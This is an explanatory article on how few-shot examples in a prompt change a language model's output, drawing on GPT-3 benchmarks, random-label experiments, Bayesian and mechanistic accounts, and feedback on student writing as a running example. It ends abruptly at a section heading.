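# Changing a Language Model's Behaviour with Few-Shot Examples in the Prompt

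## What few-shot examples are and what GPT-3 showed

Few-shot prompting means giving a language model a few worked examples of a task and then a new case to complete. The examples are ordinary text. They don't retrain the model, and they affect its output only while they remain in the text it is working from. The practice became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3, and developers now use it for jobs as different as sorting product reviews and imitating a house style.

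Few-shot examples are good at setting the form of an answer, but it is much less certain that they can replace a narrow habit from training with a broader understanding of the task. Feedback on student writing is a useful test case because a model's comments can be accurate and well phrased yet cover the same few things regardless of the draft, whereas teachers tend to vary theirs with the draft and the student.

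### From next tokens to worked examples

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Software generates an answer by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again. Numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, determine the probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge collection of text well.

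The prompt is the text that a person gives a model. The prompt and the answer must both fit in the context window, which every model has and which is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Researchers call it in-context learning when something in the prompt changes what a model does while its weights stay fixed.

A base model has been trained only to predict text. GPT-3, as OpenAI first described it, was a base model. Given a question about a sore throat, a base model may answer, or it may continue with three more questions, since a page of questions is also a common kind of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and behave as an assistant, so it answers. A reasoning model is an instruction-tuned model that has also been trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Prompt engineering*, OpenAI's current guide for developers,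 compares a reasoning model to a senior co-worker who needs only a goal, and the company's other models to a junior co-worker who needs explicit instructions.

Here is a complete few-shot prompt for such a model. The sentences are new, but OpenAI's researchers used this format to test GPT-3 on correcting grammar.

```
Poor English input: She don't like the rain.
Good English output: She doesn't like the rain.
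Poor English input: We was late because of the bus.
Good English output: We were late because of the bus.
Poor English input: He have finished his homework yesterday.
Good English output:
```

The prompt breaks off after a label, and the most likely continuation is a corrected sentence, "He finished his homework yesterday." Each input-output pair is one example, or shot; many papers call it a demonstration or an exemplar. Let d be a description of the task (the prompt above has none), x₁ and x₂ the example inputs, y₁ and y₂ their outputs, and x the new input. The model computes P(y | d, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x), the probability of an output y given everything that comes before it. Without examples, it computes P(y | d, x) with the same weights.

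Present-day chat models divide the prompt into messages of different standing. A developer message carries the instructions of whoever built the application, a user message carries what the person using it typed, and the developer's text takes priority. OpenAI suggests putting examples in the developer message. The advice in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to that company's Claude models, is to wrap each example in tags so that the model can tell it from an instruction. The same two examples then look like this:

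```
Correct the grammar of the sentence you receive.
Return only the corrected sentence.

<examples>
  <example>
    <input>She don't like the rain.</input>
    <output>She doesn't like the rain.</output>
  </example>
  <example>
    <input>We was late because of the bus.</input>
    <output>We were late because of the bus.</output>
  </example>
</examples>
```

The sentence about homework comes separately, as the user's message. The model still receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens, and the examples affect the answer by coming before it, as they did in 2020.

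### The GPT-3 experiments

Before GPT-3, a team that wanted good results on a language task usually fine-tuned a model, which meant collecting thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and updating the model's weights by training on them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well a very large model could perform without fine-tuning. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for GPT-3, and ran them on more than two dozen datasets under three conditions.

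In the zero-shot condition, the model received a plain-language instruction and no examples. The one-shot condition added one example. The few-shot condition used as many examples as fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words by Brown and colleagues' average of 0.7 words per token. They drew the examples at random from each task's training set. They considered the zero-shot condition "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person can be unsure what an instruction calls for without an example. In their example, someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash might not know which columns to include or how many records to list.

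A hundred examples is far more than people now usually put in a few-shot prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic was recommending three to five. Limited space is no longer the reason for using so few, since the context windows OpenAI lists range from somewhat over 100,000 tokens to a million.

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, on four of the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Examples in the few-shot prompt | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
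|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer a general-knowledge question from memory | 64 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 15 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Random insertion | Recover a word with stray characters between its letters | 100 | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Winograd | Work out which noun a pronoun refers to | 7 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |

The 64 example questions in the TriviaQA prompt were on other subjects, so they are very unlikely to have supplied the fact GPT-3 needed for the next one. Most of the seven-point gain must therefore have come from questions that GPT-3 could already answer but got wrong without examples. Some of the gain may be due to format, because the scoring accepts only certain strings and the examples show how short an answer should be. This explanation is also supported by results on WebQuestions, another quiz dataset, where GPT-3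 scored 14.4% with no examples and 41.5% with 64. Brown and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data.

The role of form is easier to see on LAMBADA, where the right answer is always the one word that ends a sentence. A model that merely continues text has no cue that the sentence must stop there, so it spreads its probability over other plausible continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank items, each with its missing word after an arrow. With fifteen of these as examples, GPT-3 beat the previous best result by 18 points. It did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because a model needs several to recognise the pattern. The zero-shot test kept the ordinary passage format, so the ten-point gain over zero-shot reflects the new format and the examples together.

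Examples helped most on the random insertion task. The task is so artificial that it is unlikely to have appeared in GPT-3's training data, and Brown and colleagues interpreted the result as a sign of real learning from the prompt. They left open whether examples in general teach a task or only cue one the model can already do.

On Winograd the examples made no clear difference. GPT-3 was within a few points of estimated human performance without them, and 132 of the 273 test items had appeared in its training data in another format. On Winogrande, a harder set of the same kind, accuracy rose from 70.2% zero-shot to 77.7% few-shot, so the Winograd score probably stayed flat because there was little room to improve. Examples also failed where the model was bad at the task. In all three conditions, GPT-3 scored below 0.5% at restoring words spelled backwards. On WiC, a test of whether a word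 has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4% with 32 examples, no better than guessing. The researchers tried several rewordings of that prompt and none worked well. A much smaller model, BERT-Large, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning.

Brown and colleagues also found that few-shot scores, averaged over 42 benchmarks, rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. They suggested that larger models are perhaps better at learning from context. The pattern was less consistent on individual tasks. On LAMBADA, the few-shot prompt lowered the smallest model's score by 20.7 points and raised the largest model's by 10.2, but the gain had already reached 11 points in the 2.7-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, the gain rose from 2.8 points in the smallest model to 15.7 in the 13-billion-parameter model, then fell to 6.9 in GPT-3, because GPT-3 scored higher without examples (64.3%,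 compared with 41.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model).

A larger model can be better at using examples but also need them less, so whether examples help it more than they help a smaller model depends on the task. Without examples, current models can do far more than GPT-3 could. A small gain from examples today may therefore mean only that the model would have answered correctly anyway.

### Knowledge that a model does not use

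When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a plausible first sentence for a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies. It reliably produced short articles when the prompt contained three earlier news articles followed by a title and subtitle for the next. GPT-3 could already write news articles, but the first sentence alone looked more like the start of another kind of text.

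In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built an argument on this kind of gap, using health advice as her example. GPT-3's training text contained a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, and its answers to certain prompts suggested that it could apply this information. But GPT-3 was trained to predict how a text continues, and a health question on the internet is usually followed by a stranger's reply, so by default GPT-3 answered as such a stranger might. Cotra thought the model had the potential to give better advice than a person would get by asking on Reddit or Facebook. The hard part was getting it to give that advice, and telling whether it had done so if the people checking the answers understood less about medicine than the model did.

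She called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning better than some group of people at some task. She was more interested in how people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves, and she proposed practising on tasks whose results could be checked. For example, laypeople would try to steer a model towards good medical answers without help from doctors, and doctors would then judge the result. Few-shot examples were not her main remedy. The existing work she thought closest to her proposal had used human judgements of summary quality to train a model to write summaries.

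One objection to calling GPT-3 "narrowly superhuman" was that its knowledge is broad, and its defect is that it mostly uses that knowledge to imitate people. If GPT-3 beat the average person on medicine, it presumably also did so on mechanics, chemistry, politics and nearly everything else that people write about at length. A tool that got good medical advice out of it could probably get good advice out of it on anything. By contrast, AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, is truly narrow, so it has no unused store of knowledge to draw on.

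The same critic raised two possibilities. GPT-3 might represent something like the truth about a disease and then distort it to suit the forum user it is imitating, in which case a better prompt could remove the distortion. The less comfortable possibility is that its weights store sound advice and folklore alike as things people write, with nothing to distinguish them. No prompt could then separate the two unless somebody supplied an outside standard. The critic expected the reality to be somewhere in between. Another participant in the exchange defended the word "narrow", arguing that a model could learn a fairly simple pattern, such as which patients suffer which side effects of a drug, and be excellent at that while remaining poor at combining it with anything else.

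Cotra granted that her phrase was awkward. She came to prefer describing the target as tasks where weak performance seems to come mostly from misalignment (the model is not doing what people want) and less from a lack of ability, though she admitted that both notions are fuzzy. The distinction matters to anyone writing a prompt, because examples are much more likely to help with misalignment than with a lack of ability. GPT-3's scores reflect both causes. The model got some trivia questions right once the prompt held 64 examples, but it never solved the reversed words.

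The argument is outdated in one respect. Instruction-tuned models answer health questions as assistants rather than in the voice of a random forum user, and a model can have a default way of being an assistant too.

### Learned conventions and conceptions of a task

A learned convention is a habitual way of doing a task that a model picked up in training. GPT-3 showed a small one in a grammar test. One test sentence said, in a tangled word order, that Mary arranged for John to rent a house cheap in St. Louis. GPT-3 fixed the order but dropped the word "cheap", which changed the meaning. Brown and colleagues attributed the error to the model's assumptions about what "good" English is. In feedback on writing, the convention to watch for is treating the job as error correction.

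A model's conception of a task is broader. It consists of everything the model treats as part of the task and the priority it gives each thing, judged only by its outputs on varied new cases. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as understanding.

In an invented example that shows the difference, a thirteen-year-old has to write to the head teacher and argue that the school library should stay open until five. The student's paragraph and both comments on it are also invented.

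> Our library closes at three o'clock, but it should stay open until five. Many students do not have a quiet place at home. The library has quiet tables, computers and nine thousand books, and it is warm in the winter.

A narrow comment, on sentence variety:

> Four of your six sentences begin with "The library". Try starting some of them differently, and join two of the short ones together.

A broad comment, on purpose and audience:

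> You want the head teacher to change something, so it may help to think about what she needs to hear. She already knows how old the library is, but she may not know how many students have nowhere quiet to work at home. She will also wonder who is going to supervise until five. Which of these could you say more about?

The narrow comment is accurate, and plenty of teachers would make it. But if the student acts only on that comment, the paragraph will read more smoothly and still tell the head teacher how old her building is, which she already knows. The broad comment gives the student a reason to replace that sentence and something to replace it with, which may also remove some of the repetition.

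Neither comment alone is evidence of a conception. A teacher who had spent the previous lesson on sentence openings might sensibly choose the narrow one. But if a model also generates advice to vary the openings in a lab report, and in a fluent essay that rests on a false claim, the most likely explanation is a learned convention. The same would be true if a model generated a question about the audience for every draft, including those where the audience was the only thing the student had got right.

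## What examples tell the model and how they change its output

A worked example gives the model several kinds of information. Suppose a prompt for sorting film reviews contains "The plot goes nowhere" and, on the next line, "negative". The review shows what kind of input to expect. The word "negative" is one of the possible outputs, and there may be only two. The format is a sentence followed by a single word on the next line. Pairing the review with "negative" shows the rule that links input to output.

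The same division works for feedback on student writing. The input might be a thirteen-year-old's letter to the head teacher. The outputs are comments, which cover a range of topics (commas, audience, evidence) but don't come from a fixed list. The format might be three sentences that address the student and end with a question. The rule is how the comment depends on the draft, and this is the part that a learned convention harms. A model could pick up everything else from five good examples and still comment on sentence openings in every draft.

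### Examples with the wrong answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, measured how much the rule contributes. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets, 16 for classification and ten for multiple choice. Because of limited resources, they ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. They used each model with both a direct method, which computes how likely each label is given the review, and a channel method, which computes how likely the review is given each label.

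The researchers compared three prompts: one with no examples, one with 16 correctly labelled examples, and one with the same 16 inputs but labels picked at random from the possible ones. In the random version, "The plot goes nowhere" might be labelled "positive". Correctly labelled examples usually produced much better results than no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

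With two possible labels, about eight of the sixteen random labels will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a small model with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of its gain from examples on classification tasks and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of its gain on multiple choice. Its classification performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

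They then spoiled the other parts of the examples one at a time.

| Part of the example | What the researchers did to it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Put random labels in place of correct ones | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Kind of input | Put unrelated sentences in place of the real inputs | A further 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
| Set of outputs | Put random English words in place of the real labels | A further 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
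| Format | Listed inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as bad as having no examples, or worse |

The format of the examples mattered even when their contents were random. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of its classification gain when the prompt paired random sentences with random labels from the right set. It did much worse when the prompt listed only the labels.

The likely explanation is that these models could already tell a good review from a bad one. The examples helped by showing that a one-word verdict on a review should come next, and a wrong verdict shows that almost as clearly as a right one.

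However, all the tasks had a short list of permitted answers, which feedback does not. Min and colleagues suspected that correct outputs might be unnecessary for free text too, but left this untested because it is hard to write outputs that are wrong for their inputs but otherwise typical. The nearest evidence they cite is from Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, who used examples that include written-out reasoning. Wrong equations did little harm, but reasoning taken from a different example did a lot. A similar test for feedback would shuffle the teacher's comments among the drafts. If the model's new comments were just as good, it would have learned the teacher's manner from the examples but not how the teacher chooses what to comment on.

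### When correct labels matter

Results on individual tasks also differed widely from the average. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-J's accuracy on a hate-speech dataset differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels.

They repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results:

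```
accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of examples with correct labels)
```

The slope β₁ measures how sensitive a model is to label correctness. It averaged 0.309 in the main set-up, so going from all-correct to all-wrong labels would lower performance by about 31 points. On single datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

A second measure is the share of the examples' benefit that is lost when their labels are random. It equals (G − R) / (G − Z), where G is accuracy with correct labels, R with random labels and Z with no examples. If a model scored 80% with correct labels, 70% with random ones and 50% with no examples (invented figures), a third of the benefit would depend on the labels being right.

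Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Yoo and colleagues mostly used the direct method, in which labels matter more than in the channel method. They also scored plain accuracy, while Min and colleagues used a measure that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. A detailed task description in the prompt also made the model less sensitive to labels, presumably because it depended less on the examples to work out the task.

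Labels can also seem not to matter because a model can't do the task even with correct examples, so wrong ones can't make it much worse. On the datasets where labels seemed not to matter, with slopes under 0.1, the models were barely better than chance. Yoo and colleagues also checked whether random labels did harm merely by changing the proportions, for instance by making hate speech look more common than it is. With equal numbers of each label, the average slope on the imbalanced datasets was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX. So the rule in the examples does often matter, and a small average effect across many tasks doesn't reliably predict the effect on any one of them.

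### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explained the conflicting results by separating two abilities. Task recognition means using examples to identify a task that the model already knows. It needs the inputs and the labels but not the pairing between them, so shuffling the labels does no harm. Task learning means acquiring an input-to-output rule that the model did not already favour, which requires the pairing.

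The researchers tested three families of base models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. To isolate recognition, they gave the examples random labels. To isolate learning, they removed all wording about the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "negative" might become 1 and "positive" 0. They drew a new assignment for every prompt. Nothing in a model's training links a negative review to the number 1, so the model can only learn which symbol to use from the labelled examples in the prompt.

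With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, was about ten points better than guessing. With arbitrary symbols, small models did badly however many examples they had, and large models improved steadily. At 16 examples, GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT matched their own accuracy with ordinary correct labels. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. (Flipped labels are a harsher test, because the model's prior then favours the wrong answer.)

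The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed models through training and found that recognition and learning competed. The stronger the competition, the worse the models were at using examples.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the line between task recognition and task learning may not be sharp. A model that handles arbitrary symbols might be connecting the pattern to something it already knows, which they say could be an advanced form of task recognition. The distinction is still useful for feedback on writing. A model trained on a large share of the internet has almost certainly processed comments by good writing teachers, so examples may only have to pick out that way of commenting. But if a school has its own policy, such as giving first drafts one question and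 no corrections unless a sentence is impossible to follow, the model may need to learn the rule from the examples.

### Examples as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explained mathematically how examples could identify a task the model had already learned. According to a 2023 survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, it was the first work to treat the process as Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

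Their starting point is that a document hangs together. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that can tell from the opening lines that it is in a biography will predict the rest better. Training on next-token prediction therefore rewards working out what kind of document the text belongs to. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a concept. At prediction time, the model behaves as though it were averaging over concepts:

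```
P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of
    P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)
```

On its own, the line "Marie Curie was" could continue in many ways, including "a physicist" and "born". If the prompt first gives "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Polish" becomes the most likely next word. Those two lines are far more probable in text that pairs names with nationalities than in other text, so P(concept | prompt) shifts towards that concept.

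The same arithmetic applies to feedback. Suppose only two concepts are possible: a narrow conception, in which comments correct errors, and a broad one, in which comments respond to whatever the draft most needs. Suppose that before any examples the broad conception has a probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Now add an example in which the teacher asks about the audience. If such a comment on such a draft is three times likelier under the broad conception, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three. After n examples of this kind:

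```
odds of the broad conception = (1/99) × 3ⁿ
```

Five examples give 243/99, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 71%.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on how well each one separates the two conceptions. Suppose the teacher's comment points out a confusing sentence. An error-corrector would probably have pointed it out too, so the comment may be only 1.2 times as likely under the broad conception. It would then take 26 such examples for the probability of the broad conception to pass 50%.

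| Number of examples | Each 3 times likelier | Each 1.2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 5.9% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 27.9% |
| 26 | over 99.9% | 53.6% |

An example can also make the intended conception less likely. If a comment on sentence openings is half as likely under the broad conception as under the narrow one, adding it to the five good examples lowers the probability of the broad conception from 71% to 55%, even if the draft needed exactly that comment.

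These figures are invented, and the calculation allows only two conceptions. In practice, a third possibility such as "always ask about the audience" would fit five audience comments even better than the broad conception does, so those comments would support it more strongly. The calculation also assumes that every example is equally informative and that the examples are independent once the conception is fixed, so their ratios can be multiplied.

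Real examples are not independent. If all five come from the same teacher and the same assignment, a second comment about audience is unsurprising after the first, whichever conception is right. The ratio for each example should therefore take the earlier examples into account. If the first example is three times as likely under the broad conception, and each of the other four is only 1.2 times as likely given the examples before it, the five raise the probability of the broad conception to just 6%.

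Xie and colleagues had to deal with a different kind of dependence. Whoever writes the prompt may choose the examples separately, but the model learned from continuous documents, where neighbouring sentences belong together. A jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under any concept, and such jumps add noise at every join. They proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the joins add in noise. In symbols, where θ* is the concept behind the prompt and θ is any rival:

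```
KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ  >  ε(start) + ε(delimiter)
```

Each KL term is the average amount by which one token of an example favours θ* over θ, on a logarithmic scale. The ε terms bound the noise from starting each example afresh and from the separator between examples. Longer examples help because they add more KL terms to the left side, and input tokens count as well as output tokens.

The proof assumes a simplified kind of text and a model that has learned its distribution perfectly. To see whether real networks behave similarly, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts, about ten million tokens in all, and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the training documents came from only one concept, extra examples made no difference. When the prompts came from concepts that were absent from training, the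 examples failed. These results suggest that examples can lead a model to use a concept it learned in training, even one that was initially improbable, but cannot teach it a new one.

### Prompts and steering on one scale

Multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's logarithm to the log-odds. An example that is three times likelier under the broad conception therefore adds about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) to the log-odds, whatever they were before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used this scale in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* to compare prompting with activation steering, a very different way of controlling a model.

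Activation steering changes a model's internal state directly. Researchers run the model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't, average the internal states for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that points from one behaviour to the other. They then add a multiple of it to the model's state while it generates an answer. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the prior while examples supply evidence, and that both simply add to the log-odds of the target behaviour:

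```
log-odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)
```

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of each unit of steering. N is the number of examples, and γ sets how strong their evidence is. The discount α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. When α is zero, every example adds the same amount, as in the feedback calculation.

A logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), turns log-odds into a probability along an S-shaped curve. A small addition to the log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This multiplier is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%, so the same evidence changes the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. The curve flattens again near 100%. In the table above, the first three strong examples raise the probability of the broad conception from 1% to 21%, and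 the next two raise it to 71%. A developer who tries two examples, sees no change and gives up may be stopping just before the probability starts to rise quickly.

The formula also gives the number of examples at which the target behaviour becomes the likelier one:

```
N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))
```

With the feedback figures, b is −4.6 and γ is 1.1. Without a discount, the crossing comes at the fifth example. With α at 0.5, it comes at the 18th, but steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would bring it forward to the sixth.

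The formula was fitted to results from Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model that was given various personas through examples and steering. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results left out of the fitting. This close fit alone is weak evidence of Bayesian inference, because the formula has four adjustable constants and many processes produce an S-shaped curve. The effects of examples and steering also added together, as predicted, which is better evidence. The formula describes averages over many prompts, not single answers, and it covers only one behaviour and its opposite, whereas feedback can go wrong in many directions. Steering also stopped working predictably when it was too strong, and had no clear effect on some models.

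### The machinery inside the model

The Bayesian account describes the model's inputs and outputs, while other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that turn one into the other. In a language model, every token has an internal state at each layer, and attention carries information from one token's state to another's. A unit called an attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head passes on.

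An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and, a page later, reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the process has three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, another head records in each token's state which token came before it. The state of "Okafor" now includes the information "preceded by Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Mrs" that matches the key of any token preceded by "Mrs". Most of its attention goes to "Okafor".
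3. The head passes on the value of "Okafor", which makes "Okafor" the likely next word.

Pan and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues with identifying these heads in small models and Bansal and colleagues with identifying them in a large one. The heads would likely help a model keep to a format, since a few-shot prompt repeatedly puts the same label before the same kind of text. But copying cannot produce an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as "yellow" for "corn →" after the examples "apple → red" and "lime → green".

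To apply the examples to a new word, the model needs some summary of the task, and Hendel and colleagues found one in 2023. They ran a model on a prompt that used arrows to link each example word to its answer, and saved the model's state at the last arrow, in a middle layer. They called this saved state a task vector. When they ran the model on a new word with no examples and inserted the task vector at the same point, it gave the right kind of answer, as though the examples had been there. Todd and colleagues built a similar "function vector" from the average outputs of a small number of attention heads, and got the same kind of effect by adding it to the model's state.

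Sometimes the summary is close to an ordinary word. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a prompt with a single example, Germany and Berlin, followed by Japan. The test was whether "Berlin" would make the word "capital" appear in the model's intermediate computations, though the prompt never mentions capitals. Only some datasets produced a recognisable task word. For film reviews, "sentiment" was barely noticeable.

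Adding a function vector is a form of steering, which can have the same effect as an extra prompt token in a narrow case. Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's state makes an attention head produce exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have produced. The change alters both how much attention the token receives and what it passes on. The proof covers one head in one layer, with everything else fixed. The match generally got worse as they added more prompt tokens, so a few-shot prompt of several hundred tokens is far from the case where the match is exact.

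Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, asked whether examples improve a model's internal picture of a problem or only its use of that picture. They laid out names of fruit on a grid, typically four by four, and gave the model a list of 48 to 80 fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares, but not the grid itself. They then gave it a few sample pairs to show what "two steps to the right" meant, and asked it to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Earlier work had found that models fail at this task even when their internal states reflect the layout of the grid.

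Each few-shot example in this experiment was a complete problem, with its own walk, sample pairs and answer. The fruits were in different places in each problem, so the model could not copy an answer from an earlier one. Examples raised accuracy for all three Qwen3 models in the main test and on all five grid shapes. The gains levelled off towards 32 examples.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal states which squares are neighbours. It did equally well with no examples and with 32, so the examples had not improved the model's representation of the grid. They had moved it, in a direction almost at right angles to its original position, and a probe trained on prompts without examples could no longer read it properly. When the researchers erased the grid information, performance fell further with examples in the prompt than without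 them, even after they allowed for the damage from erasing something unrelated.

The model represented the grid either way, and examples made its answers depend on it. Cotra described a similar gap in GPT-3's health advice between what a model has learned and what it does by default. If feedback works the same way, a model may already detect that a student wrote a letter without considering the reader, yet comment only on the sentences. Examples could lead it to include that problem in its comment. However, a puzzle about fruit on a grid is very different from a student's letter, and this work didn't test feedback.

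### How well the Bayesian account fits

The account explains the random-label results well. A review, a one-word verdict and a familiar layout are each much more likely to appear in text about opinions than in most other text. A wrong verdict is evidence that the prompt is not that kind of text, but the rest of the example can easily outweigh it. The account also explains why a single example sometimes does harm, as it did to GPT-3 on the missing-word task. The transition from the example to the question is unusual text, and one example may not provide enough information to make up for it. Xie and colleagues saw performance drop in the same way on some of their artificial data, then recover as they added examples.

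The account has more trouble explaining how models learn new rules. The small models trained on artificial documents failed on unfamiliar concepts, yet large models can learn to label a dull film "1". GPT-3 learned to match sports with animals and vegetables with sports, pairings that surely never appeared in its training data. It may have recognised a more general concept, that items of one type go with items of another. But if any rule a model picks up counts afterwards as a concept it already had, the account no longer predicts which rules examples can convey.

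Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a direct test. One can show a model 50 tosses of a biased coin, note the probability it gives to heads, then let it generate more tosses and see what it predicts later. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so for a Bayesian reasoner who treats the order of tosses as irrelevant, the prediction should not drift on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

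Most of the models passed when they generated 25 tosses, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common at 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on simple written records of patients with and without a symptom. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses, and the spread of its implied estimates of the coin's bias shrank more slowly than it should have as the number of observed tosses grew. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

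Their result rules out exact Bayesian inference on data whose order doesn't matter, at least for models up to GPT-4. It is weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' version, in which the model infers what kind of document it is in, because order does matter in documents. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A developer who rearranges five feedback examples may therefore get different comments, even though the simple calculation gives 71% for every order.

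## Deciding between examples, instructions and both

A developer who dislikes a model's comments on student writing can describe better ones, show the model a few examples, or do both. A description takes a sentence or two. Examples take longer to prepare because someone has to find suitable drafts and write a comment worth imitating on each. They also make every later request longer.

### What to show and what to say

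Examples are best for qualities that people recognise more easily than they describe. The instruction "Be encouraging but honest, and keep it short" fits thousands of comments, many of them bad. One forty-word comment from a good teacher shows how long a comment should be, how much praise to include, what vocabulary suits a thirteen-year-old, and whether to give the answer or let the student find it. The teacher may never have put some of these standards into words. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* similarly advises programmers who can't describe what they want in detail to point the model to a reference, ideally existing code.

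Google's *Prompt design strategies* includes a small demonstration in which a model was asked to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms. It picked the longer one because it gave more detail. A second prompt first showed two other questions, about blue skies and earthquakes, with the shorter explanation marked as the answer to each. The model then picked the shorter explanation of snow, although nothing in the prompt mentioned length. But the examples don't show what to do when a short explanation is wrong, which one sentence of instruction could settle.

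Instructions are better than examples for stating scope, exceptions and priorities. Take the rule "ignore spelling unless it makes a sentence impossible to follow". To convey it by examples alone, a teacher would need some drafts with harmless misspellings that the comments leave out, and others with serious misspellings that the comments mention. Even then, leaving out a misspelling could mean either that the teacher doesn't care about spelling or that something else in the draft was worse.

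Priorities are even harder to show with examples. If a teacher weighs five kinds of problem when choosing what to comment on, there are 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and showing which problem comes first in each pair could take ten drafts, each containing both problems. Four well-chosen drafts would be enough if the model treated the priorities as one consistent ranking. An instruction can list all five in order in one sentence.

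An instruction can also include a reason. Anthropic contrasts a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them, and says Claude can generalise from the explanation. The reason would also apply to emoji, for instance, which the ban doesn't cover. Three examples that happened to contain no ellipses would not reveal that there was a rule.

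Examples can also convey more than their writer intended. Google's *Include few-shot examples* uses one example to get a model to list a phone's specifications in JSON, a format that stores data as named fields, with the names in lowercase. The model did this, but it also added a field for the product's name, which it had left out before, because the example had one. That addition was harmless, but in feedback to students, the model might add a question to the end of every comment, whether or not the student needs one.

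### Whether a description can replace the examples

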